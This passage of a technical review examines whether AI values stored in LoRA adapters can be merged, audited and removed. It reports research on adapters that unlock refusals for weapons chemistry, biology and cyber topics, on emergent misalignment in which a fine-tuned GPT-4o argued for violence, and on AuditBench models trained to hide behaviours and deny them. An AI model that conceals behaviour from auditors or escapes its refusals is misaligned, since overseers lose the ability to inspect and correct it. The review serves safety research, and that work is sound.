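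Other results are mixed. *Souper-Model* (2025) found that several assumptions behind TIES and DARE failed in practice and that both methods caused severe drops in performance in areas such as tool use, where a simple average of well-chosen models did better. Neither method fixes the problem with the neuron above. The two adapters have no conflicting signs, and TIES leaves zeros out of its averages, so if trimming keeps both entries, the merged weights are (0.6, 0.6) and the neuron still outputs 0.2.

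### Does orthogonality keep adapters apart?

Most of the relevant studies suggest that an auditor couldn't certify a combination of adapters by computing a few cosines between their updates, because even nearly orthogonal updates can interfere with each other.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, made the outputs of image LoRAs strictly orthogonal. They trained one LoRA for each of 30 objects on the image generator SDXL, then merged them in pairs. In each layer, a random mask assigned each output coordinate to at most one of the two LoRAs, so their contributions could not overlap. Because masking alone might change the images, they also tested ordinary random dropping at the same rate, which allows overlap. Each method produced 1,740 images.

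Five people judged which image better showed both objects. They split almost evenly between the orthogonal version and the version with ordinary dropping, 52.7 to 47.3 percent, so orthogonality had no visible benefit. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version 81.3 percent of the time, mainly because the pictures looked better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interaction between adapters sometimes helps. The study had few judges and tested only images, but the result is what one would expect if contributions that don't overlap in one layer mix in the next.

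A test on a language model supports the same conclusion. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, with a new LoRA for each. In one version, a penalty pushed each new LoRA's input directions away from those of the earlier ones. The penalty cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 44.4 percent without the penalty and 46.7 percent with it, over three runs. The overlap was already tiny without the penalty, so there was little to gain by reducing it, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong.

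The training data for the later facts mattered much more than the geometry. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others. Accuracy on the first fact fell to 8 or 9 percent when they taught each later fact by repeating one sentence, but stayed between 44 and 48 percent when they used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. If values behave similarly, whether an honesty adapter keeps working depends largely on how developers train whatever comes after it, so inspecting the honesty adapter can't establish whether it will last.

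#### Why a small cosine is no evidence of different content

In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate rank-8 LoRA on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average cosine between two of the updates was 0.0066, and none of the 11,175 pairs exceeded 0.013. Random initialization can produce cosines this low even between adapters that learned the same thing. Each LoRA begins with a random A matrix, which at first lets it respond to only 8 of several thousand input directions. Two LoRAs that received identical training signals through different random A matrices would have a cosine of about 8 divided by the number of directions, which averages 0.0018 in this model. The measured average was nearly four times that, apparently because training moved the A matrices toward directions useful to all the adapters.

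Orthogonality did not preserve the facts either. Pulici and colleagues tested recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences, without showing the model the article. Merges of 16 or more adapters kept only 12 to 16 percent of the advantage that each article's own adapter had over the base model, with margins of error that include zero. One adapter trained on all the articles together kept 94 percent. Some of the loss must come from dilution rather than conflict, because a merge of 16 gives each adapter a sixteenth of its weight.

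The same merges scored well on an easier test, keeping 87 to 89 percent of the advantage when the article was in the prompt. But an adapter for an unrelated article kept 82 percent, so the test mostly measured a general skill of finding answers in a text. An auditor who tests a merged honesty adapter with prompts that ask the model to be honest could likewise mistake a general skill for learned honesty.

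#### The case for simple addition

Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025) report the most favorable evidence in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*. They trained rank-4 LoRAs for GPT-2 Small on questions and answers about mathematics, medicine and finance, added them at full strength, and compared each sum with one LoRA trained on the pooled data.

| Adapters added | Typical cosine by layer | Perplexity, pooled training | Perplexity, added LoRAs | Change |
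|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and medicine | 0.051 | 482.9 | 438.9 | −9.1% |
| Math and finance | 0.058 | 93.8 | 98.1 | +4.5% |
| Finance and medicine | 0.071 | 205.6 | 262.3 | +27.6% |
| All three | not given | 127.8 | 191.3 | +49.7% |

Adding two adapters together beat training on pooled data for one pair and nearly matched it for another. Results got worse as the cosine similarity between the adapters rose. This is some evidence that orthogonality helps, but it comes from only three pairs. The perplexities were also so high that none of these models handled its subject well, and adding a third adapter made the results considerably worse.

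A much larger study, *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026), computed four weight-based measures of conflict between task vectors, including cosine similarity and the share of opposite signs, and found that none correlated much with how badly a merge failed. The severity of failure did correlate with how differently the fine-tuned models represented their inputs internally. If two models' representations of the same sentence are far apart, no average of the two can be close to both.

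### How much damage merging does

Cao, Ran and colleagues also measured how often merging fails. They merged 25 random groups of eight public LoRAs for Mistral-7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst performance loss was more than 30 percent. Only one group stayed within 10 percent of the separate adapters' performance.

The losses were concentrated in particular tasks, largely regardless of the merging method. When eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B were merged, accuracy at recognizing duplicate questions fell from 88.0 to 63.2 percent with all five methods. The identical scores suggest that the merged models were giving the same answer every time. Accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell by less than two points with four of the methods. An average over the eight tasks would have hidden this difference, just as an average over several values could hide the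 loss of one.

*Audit Before You Merge* measured how merging affects abilities the model already had. It used four LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine). All four had passed its checks for a matching base model and a non-trivial weight change.

| Merging method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.707 | 0.628 |
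| Plain addition | 0.603 | 0.445 |
| Task arithmetic, half strength | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| MagMax (largest change per weight) | 0.685 | 0.524 |

Simply adding the adapters together lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, by 10 points and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 18, while scores on a harder mathematics test hardly changed. Combining them with task arithmetic or TIES kept the GSM8K score at its original level and lowered the HumanEval score by less.

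Interference explains only part of this. Several of the adapters lowered scores when attached alone, and none improved GSM8K, so a method could do well on that test by applying less of each adapter. In a search over coefficients, the best coefficient for the mathematics adapter on a sample of GSM8K problems was −0.5, which means subtracting the adapter at half strength. Applying adapters at half strength is a sensible way to protect the base model's abilities, but a refusal adapter at half strength may not make the model refuse.

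Checking the files mattered as much as the choice of method. Including the one adapter trained on the wrong version of Llama roughly doubled the loss on GSM8K, to 21.7 points. Only 7.5 percent of 80 randomly sampled public LoRAs passed the checks. An adapter that passes can still contain a backdoor, because the checks compare versions and sizes but don't test behavior.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merging independently fine-tuned models often produced a model with better general ability than any of them had alone, as long as the merged weights stayed close to the base model's. Methods that moved the weights far from the base caused forgetting.

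In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained 639 LoRAs for Llama-3.2-3B, each correcting one factual error, and merged them in random groups. The most robust LoRAs kept working whichever others they were merged with. The size of the weight change barely predicted robustness (a correlation of 0.10), but the base model's knowledge did predict it, with corrections surviving best where the base model had nearly known the answer.

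This is encouraging for a value that the base model largely has already, but bad news for one that runs against the base model's usual behavior, which is where a developer most needs the adapter. However, the test only checked whether the model still answered correctly about each fact after the merge. It didn't look for new behavior that appears only when adapters are combined.

### Suppressed behavior that returns

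Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, reports a case closer to what worries overseers. Qwen3-14B can write out its reasoning before it answers. Zou trained one LoRA on a corpus of medical text and another on medical instructions, and combined them as

W + α × (text adapter) + (1 − α) × (instruction adapter)

When the prompt forbade visible reasoning, the instruction adapter mostly suppressed it. As α increased, markers of reasoning returned, even though the prompt still forbade them.

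The finding is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The two coefficients add up to 1, so at α = 0.8 the instruction adapter has only a fifth of its strength, and the reasoning may have returned simply because the suppression had weakened. The headline figure of 3 to 15 times as much leakage comes from comparing the text adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, not from a merge. Zou acknowledges that the training corpus may contain written-out reasoning. A better test would hold the instruction adapter at full strength and add the text adapter gradually.

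Still, adapters commonly just suppress a behavior the base model already has, as the adapter did here. Anything that weakens or counteracts such an adapter can bring the behavior back, including a merging method that scales every adapter to protect general ability. The same risk applies to a refusal adapter on a base model that can comply. Zou found that the internal states under permissive and strict prompts diverged mainly in the last 6 to 10 layers, so an auditor at least knows where to look. In one reasoning model, subtracting one direction from the output scores cut violations of the strict prompt from over 80 percent to under 35 percent.

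Combined adapters can also lack a behavior that developers expected. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live, then asked the combined model where a person's spouse lives. With only those two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10 percent, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, adding two such adapters blends their separate answers instead of using the first answer to find the second.

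Many rules about conduct have this two-step form. If one adapter teaches a model to recognize that a user is probably a child, and another teaches it what to withhold from children, each adapter could pass its own tests while the combined model recognizes that a user is probably a child and still fails to withhold what it should.

### Routing and restricted writing

The obvious way to avoid interference is to keep the adapters separate and have a router read each prompt and attach one of them. The model then behaves exactly as it did when that adapter was tested alone. But the auditor also has to understand the router, since even an adapter that works perfectly has no effect on a prompt if the router doesn't select it. Chen, Hoang and colleagues tested a router that selects adapters based on the adapters' weights. They found that it didn't always make good use of an adapter trained on the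 exact question type, particularly in smaller models and with unfamiliar names.

Routing works better when adapters are divided by language or customer than when they are divided by value. A single answer may involve several values, and a router that attaches only one adapter leaves out the others. If the router switches adapters from word to word, they can interfere with each other again, because the model computes later words from internal states that a different adapter helped to produce.

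Another approach is to train the parts so that they expect company. GRAM's modules, which learned beside a shared core, could run together without the losses that separately trained LoRAs suffered. With finished adapters, a developer can instead restrict how a new one connects to the old ones, as in READ, a method from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*. For one old skill and one new one, READ uses

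ΔW = B₁G₁₁A₁ + B₂(G₂₂A₂ + G₂₁A₁)

The G's are small matrices, and the old skill's term stays frozen. The new skill can use the old skill's input directions through G₂₁A₁, but READ excludes the term B₁G₁₂A₂, which would send the new skill's inputs to the old skill's outputs.

The researchers added skills one at a time to two small language models, up to six in all. An addition succeeded if it closed at least half of a set performance gap on the new task, lowered scores on old tasks by no more than 2 points on average, and lowered no old task's score by more than 5. READ succeeded in 72 of 92 additions, while most merging methods succeeded in few. On READ's worst set of tasks, additions failed because the models learned too little of the new skill, not because old skills were damaged.

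The restriction protects old tasks less than its name suggests, because the new term B₂(…) still adds to the layer's output on those tasks, and every later layer receives the result. The restriction may not be the source of the gains either. When the researchers varied which connections they allowed, all the variants scored within 0.017 of each other on average, with overlapping margins of error. The gains more likely come from the data, because READ trains on examples from all the old tasks at every addition, while most of the methods it beat use no such examples.

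READ makes it harder for an overseer to remove the old skill, because deleting its matrices also deletes A₁, which the new skill was trained to use. An engineer could keep A₁ and delete only B₁, but the new skill would still have been trained with the old one attached, which is the same one-weight problem. READ also merges everything into the base weights, so a skill can be removed only if the developer kept the separate files.

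### The number of combinations to audit

The sycophantic GPT-4o update may have been an example of the neuron's behavior in a deployed product. Testing each part alone, or even every pair, doesn't establish that the full combination is safe. For example, the neuron could have three inputs, with each of three adapters supplying a weight of 0.4. With one adapter the sum is 0.4 − 1, and with two it is 0.8 − 1. Both are negative, so the output stays at 0. With all three the sum is 1.2 − 1, so the neuron outputs 0.2.

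A set of n adapters that can each be on or off has 2ⁿ possible configurations, so twenty adapters have 1,048,576. Testing the twenty one at a time covers 20 of those, and testing every pair covers another 190. If operators can also run each adapter at half strength, the twenty adapters have about 3.5 billion configurations. Most of these are probably harmless, but cosines and sign counts are poor predictors of which ones are harmful.

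A developer can make the problem manageable by allowing fewer configurations. A product that always runs all twenty adapters needs one full audit, and testing the removal of any single adapter in advance adds twenty more. Withdrawing a second adapter would still produce a model that nobody has tested, and in an emergency the developer would have to release it anyway or go back to an older checkpoint. The approval also has to specify the exact files, their scales and the merging method, since the same four adapters scored 0.445 or 0.561 on HumanEval depending on how they were merged.

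## Whether values come in separable parts

Most merging experiments combine skills or facts. Values may be harder to combine, because two values can require different answers to the same prompt. When someone shares a weak first novel, kindness may favor praise while honesty favors criticism. If no possible answer satisfies both values, they have a conflict of aims, which no set of weights can remove. In a conflict of storage, some set of weights would satisfy both values, but training or merging didn't find it. One example is the neuron that pushed a model toward flattery only when two adapters were attached, since neither adapter was meant to teach flattery.

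Training one model on both values together helps distinguish a storage problem from a conflict between the values. If that model satisfies both values and a merged model doesn't, the merge has a storage problem. If the jointly trained model fails too, the values probably conflict, although a bad mixture of training data can cause the same failure.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, trained helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately and then combined them. They used DPO to update all the weights of two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They made five versions of each model, one for each value, one for helpfulness with honesty, and one for helpfulness with harmlessness. They measured helpfulness mainly with tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and honesty with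 a test for made-up facts. Their harmlessness score is the average of a safety test and a test of whether the model answers innocent requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Trained for | Honesty, Llama | Safety, Llama | Innocent requests, Llama | Honesty, Mistral | Safety, Mistral | Innocent requests, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
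| Helpfulness | 55.0 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 60.6 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Honesty | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Harmlessness | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training benefits all three values, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. The scores only partly support this. Helpfulness training lowered honesty in Mistral. It also made both models slightly less safe, and their harmlessness scores rose only because they refused fewer innocent requests. Honesty training made both models safer but lowered their harmlessness scores, only because they refused more innocent requests. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score by three points and Llama's by almost nothing.

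The weight delta from Mistral's honesty training also raised the model's safety score by six points, possibly because examples of honesty teach a model to be cautious in general, which makes it refuse more requests of every kind. An overseer who subtracted that delta to undo a fault in the honesty training would probably lose the safety gain as well.

#### Merging compared with joint training

Yang and colleagues then merged the five versions of each model, using twelve existing methods and one of their own. For comparison, they trained single models on mixtures of all the data. They scored each result by its average percentage gain over the starting model on the three values. Their merging method did best, with gains of 15.0 percent for Llama and 3.4 percent for Mistral, compared with 10.2 and 1.5 percent for the best data mixture. Simply averaging the weights did worse than the best mixture,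 with gains of 7.4 and 0.04 percent.

The 15 percent gain is less impressive than it sounds, because most of it comes from innocent requests, where Llama's score rose from 27.0 to 69.3. Its safety score fell by about a point. The same improvement in points also produces a larger relative gain where the starting model scored lower.

Honesty in Mistral is a better test of whether merging preserves a separately trained value. Honesty training alone raised the score from 62.2 to 65.2, but all thirteen merged models scored below 62.2. The three models trained on mixed data did no better than about 62, so storing the values separately doesn't seem to be the only problem. The training data for different values may conflict. The merges included the version trained for helpfulness with harmlessness, which scored only 50.6 on honesty. Merging again without that version would have been an easy test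 of removal, but the main comparison has no merge with one version left out.

*OrthAlign* (2025), which confines training for different aims to orthogonal subspaces, offers some evidence that better storage can help. It reports the highest average of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods it compares, so the other methods seem to have lost more performance than the conflict between the aims required. Most of them did well on one aim at the expense of the other. On one dataset, a merging method called KnOTS scored 85.5 for harmlessness and 59.7 for helpfulness, while a joint training method scored 49.5 and 79.0. But orthogonal updates can still interfere in later layers, as the image and fact-learning experiments showed.

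### Measuring whether the aims conflict

Researchers can use preference data to estimate how much two aims conflict before they train a model. The data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, scored on several qualities. If one answer is more helpful and the other more concise, the two aims conflict on that pair. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often this happened in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*. They then trained models on helpfulness and a second aim, varying the weight given to each, and checked whether both improved.

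| Second aim | Data | Pairs in conflict | Weights at which both aims improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Human scores | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | Human scores | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | Human scores | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | Human scores | 22.6% | One |
| Shorter answers | Human scores | 77.4% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 scores | 16.4% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 scores | 18.1% | None |
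| Truthfulness | GPT-4 scores | 19.2% | None |

With human scores, the conflict rate predicted the outcome well. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 774 of every 1,000 pairs, so a model that always chose the more helpful answer would choose the longer one 774 times, however its weights were arranged. (The count covers only the answers in the data. A better writer might produce one that was both shorter and more helpful.)

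With GPT-4's scores, honesty got worse at every weight, although honesty and helpfulness conflicted on fewer than a fifth of the pairs. Much of this seems to have been an artifact. The trained models rambled, in some cases averaging about 970 words per answer, and repeated themselves. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, scores for both values rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They can't tell whether the answers had improved or the scoring model just gave repetitive answers lower scores. An apparent clash between two values can therefore come from how answers are generated and scored, rather than from the values themselves or how they are stored.

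#### Interpolating between two trade-offs

Where two aims do conflict, someone has to choose a compromise, and different users may want different ones. Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheap way to offer many compromises in *Rewarded Soups* (2023). A developer fine-tunes copies of one base model on different rewards and averages their weights:

θ = w × θ₁ + (1 − w) × θ₂

An operator can change w without further training. The operator can also remove one copy's changes cleanly, because the two copies were trained separately, and setting w to 1 gives exactly the model trained on the first reward. But at w = 0.5 the model gets only half of each weight change, even if the two aims don't conflict. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, this method gained 9.6 percent for Llama and lost 0.2 percent for Mistral.

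Tsoi and Dönmez tested how closely such an average matches a model trained directly for the compromise. They trained LoRAs for a 7-billion-parameter model, weighting helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with harmlessness making up the rest. For a target of 0.3, they averaged the LoRAs for 0.2 and 0.4 and compared the result with a LoRA trained at 0.3. Over four such targets, the merged LoRAs differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.14 points on the scales of the two scoring models. Using the nearest trained LoRA instead gave a difference of 1.69 points. Adding a fifth target, 0.5, gave ten comparisons, one per scale at each target. Half showed no clear difference between merging and direct training, but at 0.9 the merged LoRA was far from the directly trained one on helpfulness. They trained each model once and tested only midpoints.

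This is useful for serving users with different preferences, but it is weak evidence that values are separable. All but the two LoRAs at the ends had already learned both aims together, so a good average of 0.2 and 0.4 doesn't require helpfulness and harmlessness to be stored apart. Tsoi and Dönmez also averaged the A and B matrices separately, which at the midpoint gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

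The last two terms belong to neither original LoRA, so an auditor who subtracted a share of B₁A₁ from the merged LoRA would leave both terms in place.

### Exceptions to refusal

The most favorable evidence for combining safety adapters comes from *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026). A vaccine researcher may need answers that a model should refuse to give most people. With PALETTE, the provider keeps a LoRA for each sensitive field and attaches the ones a verified user is cleared for.

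To build one, Tan and colleagues find a direction r in the model's internal state that goes with refusing. They then train a LoRA in a single block of the network to produce the state

h − yλr

where h is the block's original output and λ sets the strength. On prompts from the permitted field, y is 1, so the LoRA moves the state away from refusal. On all other prompts y is 0, and the LoRA learns to leave the state as it was. This amounts to training for weight disentanglement. Keeping each LoRA in one block also limits how much it can disturb the others.

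The results below are refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about weapons-related chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, and other harmful subjects.

| Field unlocked | Chemistry | Biology | Cyber | Other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cyber | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

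Each LoRA mostly affected its own field, though unlocking chemistry also lowered refusals in biology by 18 points. LoRAs could also be combined. With the hate speech and disinformation LoRAs both attached, refusals fell to 6.6 and 12.2 percent in those fields, and the model kept refusing in the others. The separation depends on the training data. When Tan and colleagues left a closely related field out of the examples meant to keep the model's behavior unchanged, the model began answering harmful requests in that field.

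Tan and colleagues list reversibility as an advantage of the design but don't test it in their main experiments. These LoRAs are reversible by construction because each was trained alone on a frozen base. This holds as long as the provider does no further training with a LoRA attached.

The LoRAs hold exceptions to refusal, while refusal itself stays spread through the base model. The exceptions are easy to separate because, unlike honesty, they depend on the subject of the prompt. Overlapping subjects could still cause problems. For example, a request for hateful disinformation belongs to two subjects and might get both shifts at once.

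### Ten values at once

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *V-RoLoRA*, try to control human values directly. An operator supplies a list of zeros and ones that marks which of ten values an answer should express. A router turns the list, v, into mixing weights for a pool of LoRAs:

ΔW = g₁(v)B₁A₁ + g₂(v)B₂A₂ + … + g_M(v)B_M A_M

The mixing weights always add up to 1. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewards answers in which a separate classifier detects the requested values.

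One measure divides the number of values both requested and detected by the number requested, detected or both. If an operator asks for three values and gets two of them plus two others, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. V-RoLoRA also averaged 0.4 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.36 for the best alternative. In 65 percent of comparisons, human judges preferred V-RoLoRA's answers to those of a LoRA that received the values in the prompt, and in 27 percent they preferred the LoRA's. But V-RoLoRA did worse than some alternatives on a measure that counts rare values as much as common ones. Its answers tended to revert to a few frequent combinations of values, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the classifier's training data.

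V-RoLoRA gives an operator some control over values, but no LoRA in its pool belongs to any one value. Switching benevolence off changes one entry in the list, and the router then generally changes the share of every LoRA, so an overseer has nothing to delete that would remove only benevolence. The pool also contributed little, since replacing it with a single LoRA lowered the score only from 0.40 to 0.39. The experiments measured control but did not test removing a value.

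### Emergent misalignment

A developer who trains only one value may still change others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned more from what the code implied about its writer than from the code itself.

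Values may not be separable if training a model to write insecure code also leads it to recommend violence. Writing insecure code doesn't require recommending violence, so both behaviors may depend on a common cause inside the model, such as its estimate of what kind of character is speaking. Components for honesty and harmlessness would then both work by changing that estimate, and removing either would affect both values.

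Some studies of the models' internals support this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment in separately trained models to attention heads, the parts that carry information between words. Some of these heads were in the same places in different models, and activations at three of those places were partly interchangeable between models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal states in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts.

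If there were only one cause, though, one would expect bad training to change all kinds of conduct in roughly fixed proportions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked this by training eight models on 13 datasets and measuring eight kinds of bad behavior outside the subject of the training data. They report each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

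shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deception from 50 to 70 percent is a shift of 0.4. The proportions varied a good deal. Training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 on average, and training on wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31, although models trained on either dataset scored zero on the usual eight questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, the largest difference in any one behavior was typically 0.28, four times what random choice of test items would produce. Many of those pairs have different base models, which could account for some of the difference. Still, the results fit several partly connected causes better than a single one.

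Emergent misalignment may also be weaker in newer models. The average shift across all behaviors and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two most recent models. Deception accounted for most of Gemma's shift. Qwen's shift may instead be small because its architecture is unusual, and in three-quarters of its layers the LoRAs didn't reach the part that mixes information between words. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once.

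### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a character trait. To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average internal states:

v = average state with the trait − average state without it

Adding a multiple of a trait's vector v while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it usually weakens the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts such vectors for 53 traits. If values were separate inside a model, steering along one trait's vector should not change the other traits.

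Steering a model toward one value often changes others too. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along either of two cultural dimensions also moved a model along the other. The two dimensions have a correlation of 0.47 across countries in the World Values Survey, so the model may simply have learned which values people tend to hold together. *Steering Geometry* (2026) treats such side effects as a good sign. In Schwartz's theory, some values support each other and others conflict, and the better steering methods reproduced this pattern, strengthening values compatible with the target and suppressing opposed ones. So an overseer shouldn't expect a good component for the value of security to leave a model's appetite for risk unchanged.

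Other overlaps don't reflect how the values themselves are related. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found similar directions for security and self-direction, which are opposed in Schwartz's theory. *PERSONA* (2026) found that opposite traits had vectors pointing in opposite directions, but the vectors for nervousness and carelessness overlapped, probably because texts often describe them together. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that many models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. Acting morally doesn't conflict with writing grammatically, so this confusion comes from how the models represent value, and better training might remove it.

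### Isolating the shared direction

A defender of separable values could accept that values share a cause and propose isolating that cause. One small subspace that causes bad conduct in general would be easier to monitor and delete than dozens of components for particular values.

Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before giving it any bad training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in internal states reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields and got four small subspaces, which overlapped more than 600 times as much as random subspaces would.

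This shared subspace strongly affected behavior. After fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning, none of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent.

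But deleting the subspace afterwards worked much less well. Removing it from the internal states of a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit it out of the weights failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions, but that part was only 0.3 percent of the total. In another, the direction came back almost entirely inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Keeping the weight updates out of the subspace during training also made almost no difference, with 26.6 percent of answers misaligned compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. Evidently, a direction that is easy to find in a model's internal states can depend on weights elsewhere.

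A better edit could still work, because all three attempts converted the directions into weights in the same simple way, and Nadaf found that the fine-tuning had made much of its change in a different set of weight directions. Nobody has yet tried removing those directions after training. Blocking them during training reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but also took away much of its ability to portray a capable villain on request.

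The model trained without the shared subspace gave no misaligned answers, but it also failed to learn the bad medical advice in its training data. A developer who wants a model to play a con artist in a story but stay honest outside it needs a finer division than the shared subspace provides. The result also depends on the method of intervention. Nadaf cites an experiment on a smaller model in which researchers steered away from the persona direction during fine-tuning instead of removing it, and misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent.

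## Auditing a behavior by inspecting the weight change

Nadaf could find the shared subspace but couldn't edit it out of the weights afterwards. Finding it is still useful to an auditor, whose first job is to learn what a round of training taught the model. An auditor who can only chat with the finished model may never find the context in which a behavior appears, but one who also has the base model can directly study the difference between the two models' weights.

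An auditor can add the delta to the base model at half or double strength and see which behaviors become stronger. The auditor can also split the delta into pieces and apply one alone, or run the base and changed models on the same text and compare their computations. These experiments don't require the developer to have kept learned values separate in the weights, though separate storage might make them work better.

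### AuditBench

To test whether an audit works, researchers need model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety, steering users toward emotional attachment, or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

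Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behavior in two ways. Some models trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behavior, and then received a prompt saying they were PRISM-4. Many of the models admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They used either supervised fine-tuning on cleaned-up answers or a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Fourteen behaviors, two ways of teaching and two ways of concealing give 56 models.

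For every model, AuditBench trained the concealment into a second LoRA while the behavior's own LoRA stayed frozen, then added the two together. An auditor who has only the sum has to recover the two components from it.

The investigator in these audits is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the audited model and may use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs. This test is lenient, since after a success someone would still have to work out which of the ten guesses is right.

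With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by generating many varied openings and having the model continue them as raw text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal states helped on some models, but on models trained with KTO they did slightly worse on average than chat alone. Success also depended heavily on the training method, averaging 51.3 percent across all tools on document-trained models with the milder concealment and 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with KTO.

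Extra evidence sometimes lowered the investigator's success rate. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered the models toward honesty, their outputs often included false admissions of misconduct. The investigator followed these leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

### Taking the weight change apart

Any matrix, including the weight delta for one layer, is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to a single direction in the layer's input and writes to a single direction in its output. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds these pieces and sorts them by strength:

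ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, the first piece measures how much of the direction v₁ is in x, multiplies that by σ₁, and adds the resulting amount of u₁ to the output. The strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

A rank-64 LoRA can have up to 64 pieces per matrix, but most of them may be tiny. The stable rank takes their sizes into account:

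stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If a matrix has singular values 3 and 1, its stable rank is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1. Keeping only the piece with singular value 3 retains 90 percent of the squared size. If the two singular values were equal, the stable rank would be 2, and keeping one piece would retain half.

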